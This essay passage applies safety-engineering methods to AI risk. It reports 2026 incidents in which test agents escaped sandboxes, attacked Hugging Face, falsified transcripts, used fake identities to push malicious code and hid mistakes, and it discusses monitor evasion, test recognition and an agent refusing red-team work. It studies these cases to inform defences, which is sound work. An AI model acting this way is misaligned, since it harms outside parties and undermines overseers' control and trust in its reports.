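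STPA alone therefore may not be enough, although a fuller STPA might have revealed some of what FRAM revealed. STPA needed little adaptation, but for an AI agent the team had to drop FRAM's assumption that technology behaves much the same from day to day. Carlucci and colleagues describe their results as exploratory. They did not rank the hazards, because they had no frequency data, and they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occurs in a real company.

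### Letting a language model make the list

Hazard analysis is slow and needs experts, which helps explain why developers of ordinary software seldom do it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, proposed using a language model for much of the work. For a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list 20 groups of people with a stake in the chatbot, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then merged the hazards into 50, also with GPT-4o's help.

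Some of the 50 entries were useful. Hong and colleagues say they would not otherwise have thought that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in hazardous conditions. Other entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing controls and not hazards in the safety engineer's sense. The team chose three entries to work on: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring and users' inability to withdraw consent. They did not choose the risk of sending hikers out in hazardous conditions, which could kill someone. The choice was reasonable for a paper meant to show that STPA can deal with more than physical danger, but it shows how easily the serious entries in a long list can go without attention.

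The researchers improved their own design. When they applied STPA to their plan for monitoring the chatbot, they found that nobody was responsible for making sure an operator looked at the dashboard. But they designed controls for only a few hazards and examined only one control action closely, and they report that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. The model made it easy to list hazards, but people still had to decide which ones mattered.

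*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that makes the listing more systematic. A language model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Conventional software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot leave out a combination by accident.

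They also applied STPA to the tool itself, since it can cite safety standards that don't exist or produce requirements too vague to test. They derived 29 principles for such tools, then had language models analyse the tool's design and counted how many of the principles the models recovered. A strong pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15. So the quality of the analysis depends a good deal on which model does it, even when the software enforces the same steps. The models were scored against the team's own list, so the test measured how well they could reproduce one STPA, not whether that STPA was right.

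### Checking the lists

Rismani, Mylius, Hong, Carlucci and their colleagues did not run FMEA or HAZOP on the systems they analysed with STPA, so their results cannot show that STPA finds more than an older method or a good discussion among experts would. Leveson describes a fairer test, which did not involve AI. A qualified team performed a HAZOP on part of a fertiliser plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions. That part of the plant later had a costly incident involving a hydrogen fire, and the HAZOP had missed one of its causes. A separate team of STPA experts then analysed the same design without knowing about the incident. They identified the causes with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

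The fertiliser study covered a single plant, and Leveson invented the method that did better. She also says that very few scientific comparisons of the two methods exist and that the published ones have weaknesses. Still, anyone could check both lists against an incident that neither team knew about, and these trials on AI had no such incident.

Carlucci and colleagues think two teams working separately would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They call this normal for methods that rely on judgement, and say the methods let others examine those judgements but do not remove them. Similar findings from different studies of AI companies would not be strong evidence of agreement, because the studies come from a small circle of researchers. Carlucci and colleagues thank Mylius for his comments, and one of them, Sean Fillingham, co-wrote another STPA study of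 loss of control.

Tetteh and colleagues compared lists produced by different language models. At first they matched items by label and found total disagreement, because two models had given the same controller different names. They then counted shared words, but comparing meanings gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher than that method did. Anyone who measures agreement between human analysts will also have to choose how to match items, and the choice could change the result completely.

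These studies also give little evidence on whether the hazards they list later occur. One hazard in Mylius's 2025 study was that an agent would create unauthorised communication channels, and in July 2026 the agents that broke into Hugging Face were using an unsanctioned message board. But that hazard was on the list he assumed at the start, so STPA did not find it, and it is general enough to fit many incidents. The fertiliser team had to identify a specific missing function in a specific plant, which would be much harder to do by luck.

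Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, for AI or anything else. Filling every slot in Tetteh and colleagues' tool ensures only that the analyst has considered every control action in the diagram. If the furniture company's diagram leaves out the nightly script, the analyst will miss the hazard even after filling every slot.

Two independent teams could at least estimate how much they had missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team has found 30 of the first team's 40, or three-quarters. If it found three-quarters of all the hazards, the total would be

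50 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 67

The two teams have found 60 hazards between them, so about seven are missing if the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to miss hazards that are hard for anyone to think of, such as those that depend on an ability nobody has tested the model for, so the number missing could be far higher than seven.

Aviation has the same problem, but its lists improve with use because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. A developer may replace a model before it has much of an operating record. STPA helps a little. It links each scenario to a control action and a hazard, so an analyst can see which entries to reconsider when the model changes, but the analyst still has to guess how the new model will behave.

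## Whether the methods cover a system that can act against its safeguards

Leveson draws whole industries in the same way as the furniture store's database, with lawmakers and regulators at the top, companies in the middle and working equipment at the bottom. Many AI researchers think this picture fails for a capable agent because the agent can also act on the levels above it. The store's agent could alter the log that the engineer reads, weaken the software that asks for approval, or talk the engineer into approving something dangerous.

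### Acting on the levels above

A former government risk modeller who recommends Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* says that any controller must be able to observe what it controls, understand what it observes, decide what to do and act on that decision. An AI agent could damage each of these abilities. Companies observe their agents largely through logs, so false logs would hide what the agents were doing. An agent that copied itself to an outside computer would be out of the company's sight and hard to switch off. A regulator with good information and full legal powers might still decide badly because lobbying had distorted its judgement.

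People would probably lose control of AI in stages, with one breach leading to the next. For instance, if AI takes over much of the research at an AI company, fewer employees will be able to notice and report problems, and a small staff may be easier to deceive or coerce than a large one. An agent wouldn't need aims of its own to do this, since a person could direct it.

People in Leveson's diagrams have always acted on the levels above them, so the claim that AI is special needs some narrowing. Companies lobby regulators, and the peanut company's staff repeated a test until it gave the result their chief executive wanted. STPA also treats false or late reports as a cause of unsafe control. The equipment at the bottom of the diagrams is what has changed. A leaking refinery pipe doesn't normally break the gauge that should reveal the leak, so the two faults coincide only by chance or through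 a shared cause that engineers can look for. An agent that deletes the wrong records may also write the report on what it deleted, so a single component can cause both the harm and the false reassurance.

### Evident and hidden failures

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer makes a related argument in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as the author's personal view. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until needing it. In a refinery, the valve that should cut off fuel to a furnace may be stuck for months without anyone knowing. If the furnace then malfunctions, the result is a deadly fire instead of an expensive shutdown.

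Engineers deal with hidden failures by testing idle equipment on a schedule. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks about once in 50 years and staff test it once a year. On average it will have been stuck for half a year when the test finds it, so the proportion of time during which the plant has no working valve is

(1 ÷ 50) × 0.5 = 0.01

or 1%. Monthly tests would bring this below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the valve behaves in a test as it would in an emergency.

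AI developers run tests with a similar purpose. They put a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving its trainers, and if it does deceive them, they have found an evident failure. An inexperienced developer might then train the model until it passes such tests. Because this training rewards any behavior that passes, the model may become more honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty, and its test score would be the same either way. The essay raises the concern that developers who do this will turn evident failures into hidden ones.

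There is some evidence that AI systems can act against their safeguards. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the year's AI incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, cites experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. It also describes a case from OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which copies of the model wrote notes for their own later use that included instructions to conceal mistakes, and often followed those instructions. OpenAI hypothesises that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. A monitor that read a fifth of the samples caught the behaviour six weeks later.

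A hidden failure need not involve misconduct. Lemieux and Abouzeid report an experiment at Anthropic in which one agent declined to invent new ways for a model to misbehave, and later agents that shared its notebook also declined. The usual measurements looked normal, and the researchers noticed only after three days. Many people would approve of the refusal, but the researchers had still lost track of what their system was doing.

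### Treating the agent as a threat

In security work, a threat is an undesirable event that can damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Khlaaf (2023) notes that a threat can lead to a hazard or count as a type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model, an approach called security-informed safety. The assessors of the discharge-letter software could list "somebody plants false instructions in the ward notes" beside "the draft leaves out a drug" and rate both by the harm to the patient.

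This approach does not require deciding whether an agent has intentions. An analyst can add "the agent disables its monitor" to the list and ask what would follow, considering the worst case, as STPA does.

Khlaaf describes security as protecting a system from its environment, but here the threat is the AI agent, which is part of the system. Engineers can get around this mismatch by redrawing the boundary so that the system consists of the guard, the logs and the staff, and the agent is part of the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby do much the same when they treat the model as untrusted.

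The assessors must also decide how strong an attacker to plan for. Testers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled person with particular tools. Security engineers make similar assumptions about an attacker's skill, time and access, and a defence is adequate only against the attacker they assumed. These assumptions are less reliable than usual for an AI agent, because testers may have missed some of its abilities and the next model may have more.

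### How well barriers hold when agents search for gaps

Partitioning, the other answer, does not rely on the agent behaving well. An agent with no route to the internet cannot attack anyone there, whatever it is trying to do. This argument is strongest when the barrier is simple and complete, such as a computer with no network connection. It is weaker when the barrier is a large program with openings for approved traffic, because large programs have flaws. An agent can search for those flaws, whereas a random fault in an autopilot would get through a gap in its partition only by chance.

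Several layers of defence help less against agents that share what they find. Suppose that three layers protect a system, and that an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a gap in any one of them. A single agent then gets through all three about once in a million attempts:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

If 1,000 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that they share every gap they find, and that all of them can use it. The chance that at least one of them finds a gap in a given layer is

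1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

so they will almost certainly get through all three. The layers are as independent as before, but the attackers no longer are.

In practice, some gaps are too hard for any of the agents to find. Still, the example shows why engineers have to separate the agents from one another as well as from the outside world. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI recommended overlapping, independent controls because a group of agents would have to get past all of them at once. That reasoning holds only if the agents cannot work through the layers one at a time and pass on what they learn.

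### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that agents under test had reached external systems or people. AISI's *Incident Report* and OpenAI's report are first-hand accounts. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare both with Anthropic's disclosures. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) makes the same comparison and also covers Google. The table lists the conditions in each case.

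| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early Opus 4.6 prototype | 17 actions by Mythos 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents in contact, about 700 in the attack | Four incidents, each with one agent working for roughly 10 to 34 hours | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
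| Internet access | OpenAI meant to block it, but agents broke through | The prompts ruled it out, but an error in a partner's test environment allowed it | AISI provided it on purpose |
| Safeguards used in products | Off | Cyber safeguards off | Cyber safeguards off |
| Task | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | No prompt stated which systems the agent could attack | Some prompts had errors, and agents had no explicit list of prohibitions |
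| Effect outside | Agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories | In the worst case, 15 systems installed a malicious package | No known harm |

Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three organisations during tests by an outside firm in May. According to Raftari, Google says the model stopped each time, but only after it had got in. Incidents also occurred outside hacking tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory, Transluce, which found that agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for weaknesses when normal retrieval failed. Transluce found this pattern as early as March. None of the attempts it found in May and June succeeded.

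### The case that these were ordinary engineering failures

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the hacking tests and the message board, and advised that the tests could continue. A week later the agents' activity made the service unavailable, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access. It repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings.

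Hugging Face had a similar problem. Its security software detected the attack but did not rank the alarm highly enough to summon the team on call, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. They compare the seven weeks between the first message and the outage to what the sociologist Barry Turner called an incubation period, in which warnings build up unnoticed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made a similar comparison, to industrial accidents that spread into the surrounding community.

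Leveson's approach includes a method for investigating accidents, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). *CAST for AI Systems* (2025), slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied it to earlier AI incidents. An investigator using CAST asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. The staff on call in June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The fault therefore lay partly in how information travelled up the company, and CAST is good at finding such faults.

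The same reading fits the other two cases. Anthropic relied on a partner's isolation measures without checking them, and AISI gave its agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists the missing prohibitions and the disabled safeguards among five factors that AISI thought might have contributed. The record therefore supports, on several points, Khlaaf's complaint that OpenAI neglected the basics.

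### The case that the component was new

Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they organised the attack themselves. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They found that one agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the rest could learn from. Some joined the attack even after writing in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task, while others refused because they considered it unethical.

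The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read these to check how they had found an answer. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Even so, the false entries are a real instance of the risk modeller's example, an agent that falsifies its logs.

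According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, an agent in the AISI tests researched the maintainers of a software project and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept malicious code. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Faulty components do not normally try to hide their faults from an inspector.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved outsider's systems from start to finish on their own. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a "major warning shot". In an early assessment, an expert told Scientific American that the agents had not invented a wholly new method, but that they stood out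 for combining several weaknesses and pursuing their goal into a live system.

Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. It relied partly on the models' written reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards the convenient answer. In follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

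Anthropic also recreated the conditions and ran different models in them. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. The faulty environment alone cannot explain that difference, which suggests that the agents' conduct still mattered after the isolation failed. One of the original incidents also suggests this, because a research model stopped when it recognised that its target was a real company.

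The operational explanation still accounts for much of the behavior. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. But instructions do not block an action, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers.

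### How the engineers' answers fare

OpenAI had already identified unauthorised outbound traffic as a hazard, and says it designed its controls for this risk as it understood the threat at the time. Identifying the hazard was not enough, because OpenAI had underestimated the attacker. It had planned for separate agents, each in its own enclosure, not for agents that shared discoveries and found flaws unknown to the software's makers.

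A control diagram drawn before the tests would probably have contained the same mistake. It would have shown many isolated agents, each connected to the service that supplied software packages, with no arrows between agents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, points out that any model like STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, represents a system only partially, and that more detail increases the risk of mistaking a successful analysis for a safe system.

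*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who thinks OpenAI relied on an assessment from the start of the test. He would reassess a long-running agent each time it gains a new capability. System safety already requires a new analysis when a system changes, but its engineers are used to changes that people make. OpenAI's agents acquired passwords, tools and collaborators while the test was running, so following Alabi's rule would require software that detects such changes and can halt the work.

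The incidents are weaker evidence against partitioning than they first appear. Anthropic's partner had left the barrier open and AISI had chosen not to have one, so neither case shows that a proper barrier would have failed. OpenAI's barrier did fail, but it included a complex service that every agent could reach. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the first step of that incident, in which a rule against using shared services did not prevent their use. It recommends keeping such services out of the test environment. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment and now requires two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work.

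Outside checks also worked during the AISI tests. The maintainer the agent tried to deceive refused the code, and a member of the public who received other material opened it in an isolated environment. Neither needed to trust the agent or understand how it worked. But they were volunteers and bystanders, not controls that AISI had designed, and an agent that keeps trying with new identities may eventually meet somebody less careful.

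Sealing off the agent is more practical in a test than in a product. A developer can measure many abilities on a computer with no outside connection, but AISI wanted to test what agents could do on the open internet, and customers buy agents that can use it. Once an agent has legitimate access, the barrier has to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones. Raftari notes that an attack on a simulated target and the same attack on a real one may look identical at the network level. He recommends that software check each target and password against an approved list before the agent can use them. Such a list is much harder to write for an assistant that can visit any website than for a hacking exercise with three targets.

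Both answers also faced an adversary with narrow aims. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to thwart human reviewers, since their efforts went into deceiving an automated scorer. It says the agents were highly explicit about this in their written reasoning, and that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Such monitoring works against agents that write down what they are doing, but the ExxonMobil engineer fears models that have learned not to.

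OpenAI's remedies could make that situation more likely. The company plans to monitor its models' reasoning much more widely and to expand training that discourages misaligned behaviour. If the training penalises whatever the monitors catch, models may learn to reason in ways the monitors miss. Lemieux and Abouzeid advise against using the monitoring to calculate rewards. This keeps the monitor informative, but the developer must find another way to correct the faults it reveals.

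People already need AI to monitor AI at this scale. Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI plans to have its own models continuously search its barriers for gaps, because it sensibly assumes that future agents will attack the controls. It would then depend on those models to report honestly the gaps they find.

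## Whether AI risk can be measured and compared with a tolerable level

An analyst who has listed a system's hazards, including what an agent might do to its own safeguards, still has to decide which are tolerable. That takes an estimate of each risk and a limit to compare it with. Older industries have both for many of their hazards, but AI developers usually have neither, and the estimate is harder to get.

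### How industries set a limit

Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. In an essay published by MIRI, a former ExxonMobil engineer gives four entries that a refinery might make, with invented probabilities. Steam from a valve scalds a worker (1 in 10 a year), an ageing tower collapses and kills bystanders (1 in 100), a heat exchanger explodes and maims someone (1 in 1,000), and a gas leak poisons an operator (1 in 10,000). Assessors often round to the nearest power of ten because they have hundreds or thousands of risks to compare.

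An entry's position on the grid determines what the company does. Managers may tolerate a fairly serious entry for a while if they have scheduled the repair and watch it closely. If they can't reduce one of the worst entries, even temporarily, they may shut the whole plant. The highest risk that well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, which is about the average American's annual risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts far more, a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, but the astronauts know the danger and choose to go.

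Once a company has a limit, it can work out how reliable each safety function must be. Suppose that the pressure in a furnace runs too high once in five years, and that it would kill an operator each time if nothing intervened. To keep the risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, the shut-off system may fail on no more than

0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000 of the occasions when the plant needs it. That corresponds to the third of the four safety integrity levels.

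Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use levels, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes as a potential analogue. But their levels depend on what a model can do, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and a model that reaches one triggers a set of safeguards. An engineer could not use such a level to calculate how often the safeguards may fail.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions instead of using a single cut-off. It first set out these regions for nuclear power stations in 1992, and its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes them for major industrial accidents. Risks in the top region are unacceptable and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A company may run a risk in the middle region only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the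 next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Suppose testers run a model n times on tasks that they picked at random from its real use, and it never fails. If the true chance of failure is p per run, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, they need enough runs to bring that probability down to 5%:

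(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs if one fails. The table applies the formula to the failure rates that Khlaaf and Myers West give for the safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Failure-free tests to show the least demanding rate |
|---|---|---|
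| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

The testers have found an upper bound, so the true rate could be much lower. Open University teaching material makes the same point about "one in a million" risks, which could be zero.

Checking the results for failures is the slow part of tests this large. A computer can run a model 30,000 times in a short while, but a person who needs five minutes to check each result would take 2,500 hours. An automatic checker is quicker, but the testers then have to know how often it is wrong.

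A low failure rate per run can still mean many failures. A popular model might complete a million tasks a day, and at 1 failure in 10,000 it would fail 100 times daily. That may be fine for spelling mistakes, but for a failure that could kill someone, the developer might want less than one a year, or 1 in 365 million runs. Showing this would take about 1.1 billion failure-free runs, or about three years of normal use, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

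Aircraft makers can't demonstrate such low rates by testing either. They rely partly on redundancy and careful development, which are less effective for learned models.

### When tests do not resemble use

The formula assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use and that each run is independent. Testers learn much less from 30,000 versions of one question than from 30,000 different tasks. Failure rates can also depend on the conditions of use. OpenAI found a hundredfold gap between product and test conditions. If the same gap held for another model, one that failed once in 10,000 runs as a product might fail once in 100 without the product's instructions and software. Testers who measured only the first rate would then badly underestimate how often the model would fail for a company that connected it to its own software.

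A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem, because its behaviour may depend on what it thinks is going on. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a model never fails when it realises that it is in a test but fails once in 1,000 runs when it doesn't, and that it recognises 99% of tests. In 30,000 tests, only 300 runs then say anything about real use. The chance that none of them fails is

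0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the testers will probably see a perfect record and conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, when it is really ten times that. They could correct for this by running 3 million tests if they knew that the model recognised 99% of them, but they don't know that.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. In the same experiments, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this reasoning made covert behaviour less likely, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Even if the training caused all of it, a tenfold risk reduction is only the minimum for the first safety integrity level, and the fourth requires at least a ten-thousandfold reduction.

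Tests could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model takes risks in simulations because nothing there is at stake. In one of the 2026 incidents, an Anthropic model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Because the error can go either way, testers cannot simply add a safety margin in one direction.

An idle valve is easier to test, because it does not behave better when somebody is checking it.

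### Khlaaf's concession

Khlaaf wants developers to use established risk assessment, but she accepts that it lacks a key input because the new and unpredictable failures of learned models "cannot be quantified as they have been for control and instrumentation systems". She adds that site reliability engineering, which internet companies use to measure and manage failures of their services, can't quantify them either. She attributes this to the models' scale and randomness.

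Rigorous development, the usual substitute for measured rates, does not work for AI because a model's design does not determine what it learns. Yet her method requires an assessor to rate how frequent each hazard is, and she expects the techniques to come from machine learning and social science.

Taken literally, "cannot be quantified" is too strong for narrow uses, because the testing formula does not require anyone to understand the model. A hospital that uses one fixed version of a model to draft discharge letters could have doctors check 3,000 randomly chosen drafts against the patients' records. If none failed to mention a drug that the ward had stopped, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 did so. It would have to repeat the check after each update and whenever its patients or record-keeping changed much. The result would cover only the mistakes the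 doctors were looking for.

Khlaaf is right about failures nobody has thought of, models that change often, and uses nobody can sample in advance. She is also right when the acceptable failure rate is very low. A nuclear plant that needs a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have to check 300,000 cases, and a shutdown system may face fewer real emergencies than that in its lifetime.

### A small chance of an unlimited loss

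No number of tests could give the probability that AI will cause human extinction, since extinction can happen only once. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the risk, which is severity multiplied by probability. Every such deployment would then be unacceptable, even if the probability were cut from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion.

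One answer to the problem of measuring AI risk and comparing it with a tolerable level is that the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") makes it easier. A developer would reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and might then deploy the model even though some risk remained.

The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test of gross disproportion compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that lowers its probability at all is worth any price, so a developer who applied the test honestly would never stop adding safeguards. Risktec, a risk consultancy, also explains that companies may weigh costs against benefits in this way only when the risk is in the middle region. In the top region, reductions are essential, and the risk is intolerable except in extraordinary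 circumstances. ALARP can therefore justify deployment only if someone has already shown that the chance of extinction is low enough for the middle region.

If an assessor counts only people alive today, the severity of human extinction is finite, at about 8.3 billion deaths. A 1 in a million chance of extinction then amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, a very large number but one that can be compared with other risks. An assessor who also counts future generations will get a much larger number, perhaps an infinite one.

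A limit on each person's risk does not solve the problem, however. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, each person's risk would equal the upper limit that Starr proposed for nuclear power, but the expected number of deaths would be 830,000 a year, and if the event happened, everyone would die at once. Because a single event can kill many people, regulators distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event with many deaths. A limit for extinction would have to be a limit on societal risk, and much stricter than the limit on individual risk.

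The refinery's matrix does not use multiplication. The ExxonMobil engineer explains that companies sort injuries and deaths into categories of severity instead of pricing them. For accidents that could kill hundreds or thousands, assessors use a larger matrix and require several layers of prevention. A company does not start such an operation unless it can show, to the required level of confidence, that the operation is safe. An assessor can add a column for extinction in the same way and ask only how small its probability must be.

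### Extinction on a refinery's matrix

The engineer applies this method to AI. Assessors plot the worst credible scenario, which for a refinery could be a reactor explosion but not a meteor strike. He treats extinction as credible because many people acknowledge that advanced AI could cause it. There have been no superintelligences from which to calculate a probability, so he uses the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. That puts AI far outside the range of risk in which a refinery would operate.

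For comparison, he uses a story about the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. By this account, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the probability was higher than 3 in a million. A 5% chance is about 17,000 times higher. However, the Manhattan Project's scientists knew the relevant physics well enough to calculate the probability, an advantage that AI developers lack.

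He admits that the comparison is rough. The survey figure covers the whole field, while a refinery's limit applies to one source of risk for one year, and he leaves out the benefits of AI and the value of future lives. If the survey's 5% were spread evenly over a century, it would come to about 1 in 2,000 a year, and if ten developers were equally responsible, each would account for 1 in 20,000 a year. That is half the refinery limit, but the refinery limit is for the death of one worker. Each developer's annual risk would still be about 17 times Compton's limit.

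The engineer's remedies would not lower the risk to Compton's limit either. He guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of ten. Even a thousandfold reduction would only lower a 5% risk to 1 in 20,000. He also complains that no major AI company has published an estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after its safeguards.

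### Whether a survey median is a probability

The weakest step in the engineer's argument is using researchers' opinions as the probability of an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 survey question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. Of the 2,778 researchers in the survey, 1,321 answered this version. Their median answer was 5%, and some very large answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The median is not an estimate of extinction alone, because someone who expected people to survive under the control of machines could also give a high answer.

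The choice of respondents also matters. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience much the same question, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The organisers attribute the gap partly to self-selection, since people who worry about AI are more likely to attend. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

Wording can make an even bigger difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that median dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether surveyors asked about the automation of labour or about AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the 2023 survey framed its extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the surveys' lead author replies that misunderstandings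 have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

Newer figures are no lower. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The question received 1,489 answers, and only about a tenth of the people contacted took part in the survey. The rise in the median from 5% to 10% may not mean much, because different wordings had already produced both figures in 2023. The answers also predate the break-ins of 2026.

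Individual estimates vary even more. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss. Both men know the technology well, but neither has a record of forecasting comparable events, because none have occurred.

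These estimates also fail to meet Khlaaf's demand that such claims be open to disproof. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* gives examples of more specific claims. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a superintelligent system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. An engineer could put these steps into a fault tree and ask experts about each one. This would show where the experts disagree, but some branches would still depend on the abilities of a system that nobody has built.

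A shorter deadline makes forecasts easier to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of them had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. With practical mitigations, the number fell to five, including weapons and cyberattacks and the centralisation of power. These two sets of answers resemble an engineer's inherent and residual risk. But a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a refinery would put in very different columns. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

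1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

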